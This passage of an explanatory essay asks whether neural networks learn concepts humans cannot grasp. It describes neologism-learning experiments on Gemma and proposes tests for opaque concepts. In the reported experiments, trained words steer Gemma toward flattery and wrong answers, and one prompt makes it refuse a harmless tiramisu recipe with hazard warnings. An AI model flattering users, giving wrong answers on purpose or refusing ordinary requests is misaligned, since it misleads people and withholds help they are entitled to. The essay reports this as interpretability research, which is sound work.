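The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a machine can outperform people by searching faster or remembering more, without using any unfamiliar concept. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and its weaker version go far beyond what mathematicians had managed, but they seem mostly to combine known ideas in new ways. But mathematical proofs are an imperfect test, because the AI systems had to write them in a language that people designed. A network's internal numbers don't have to be in such a language.

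The grandmaster study is some evidence that machines use concepts that people lack but can learn. The evidence of alien concepts in the deeper layers of a chess network is indirect. We can't infer from either what much more capable systems will do. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and counts a concept as human if at least one person can use it and communicate effectively about it. By this definition, a concept stops being non-human once someone learns it, so the alien concepts that matter most to Olah's conjecture are those that no one ever learns.

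### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people should invent words for machine concepts, just as they invented "doomscroll". They argue that calling something in a network "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human idea, whereas a new word reminds them that it may not. A good word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

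Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the researchers create a new list for the new word. They put the word in instructions paired with sample answers, then adjust only that list until the word makes the model give answers similar to the samples.

In one experiment, researchers taught the model Gemma a new word for a human concept, variety. Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69 per cent, chance of finding the number within ten guesses. Without the new word in its instruction, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and its chance of finding the number within 100 guesses was only about 20 per cent. With the word, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

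In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma to rate its own answers out of 5, then trained a word to stand for the ones it rated highly. When they asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote a tiramisu recipe in effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Its average ratings for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2, respectively. The experiment revealed a preference that nobody had specified but that was easy to describe in ordinary English.

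In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked Gemma what its new words meant. To check each description, they used it in an instruction in place of the word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0 means Gemma behaved as usual and 100 means its behavior matched the examples used to train the word.

| What the word stood for | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
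|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Gemma gave one surprising synonym, "lack", for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

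This is a small, real case of something that machines share and people don't, but people understood it as soon as they saw the results, because the concept behind the strange word was only brevity. The check also partly answers Davidson's worry about the Saturnians, because the researchers did not have to rely on Gemma's translations alone.

Anyone can understand the idea of using the word "like" often, yet Gemma's description of it worked badly. So a concept that a machine cannot explain may still be simple. The researchers chose all seven concepts they tested in this way, and all were human ideas, so these tests do not show that new words can convey a concept that people lack. People can also use a word as a switch, without knowing what it does inside the machine.

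### How to tell an impossible concept from an untaught one

A single success in understanding a concept would show that it is not opaque in principle, but failures are harder to interpret. Vlerick and Boudry set three conditions for calling people cognitively closed to something, which also suggest what researchers would have to test. The obstacle must lie in human minds rather than in, say, missing data. More time or money must not be able to remove it. It must also be complete, so partial progress counts against closure.

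Researchers could begin by showing that the machine's concept is real and reusable, and that another machine can learn it from the teaching materials. If no other machine can, the materials may be at fault. Researchers could then use examples, diagrams, new notation and tools to teach the concept to people, both individually and in teams, and test them on new cases against a comparison group that had studied something else. The tests should ask people to work out roughly what would follow from a change without running the machine, because otherwise they might only be operating it without understanding the concept. If scores kept rising with better teaching, even slowly, the concept would look like Boudry and colleagues' swamp. If scores never rose above guessing, it would look more like a wall, though better teaching might still succeed.

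People are confident that the rat will never learn the prime-number maze because they understand both prime numbers and rats, and can see what the rat is missing. The most telling observation about humans would similarly show what people are missing. Suppose researchers train machine students that differ only in how many items they can consider at once. Those limited to 10 never do better than guessing, however long they train, while those that can handle 40 learn the concept easily. Suppose people fail in the same way but learn similar concepts that need only four items, and nobody can find a way to break the harder concept into smaller steps. The researchers would then have an explanation for the failure, and could use it to predict which other concepts people would be unable to learn. If those predictions kept coming true, they would be good evidence that the concept was opaque in principle,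 although someone could still overturn that conclusion by inventing a notation that reduced the 40 items to four.
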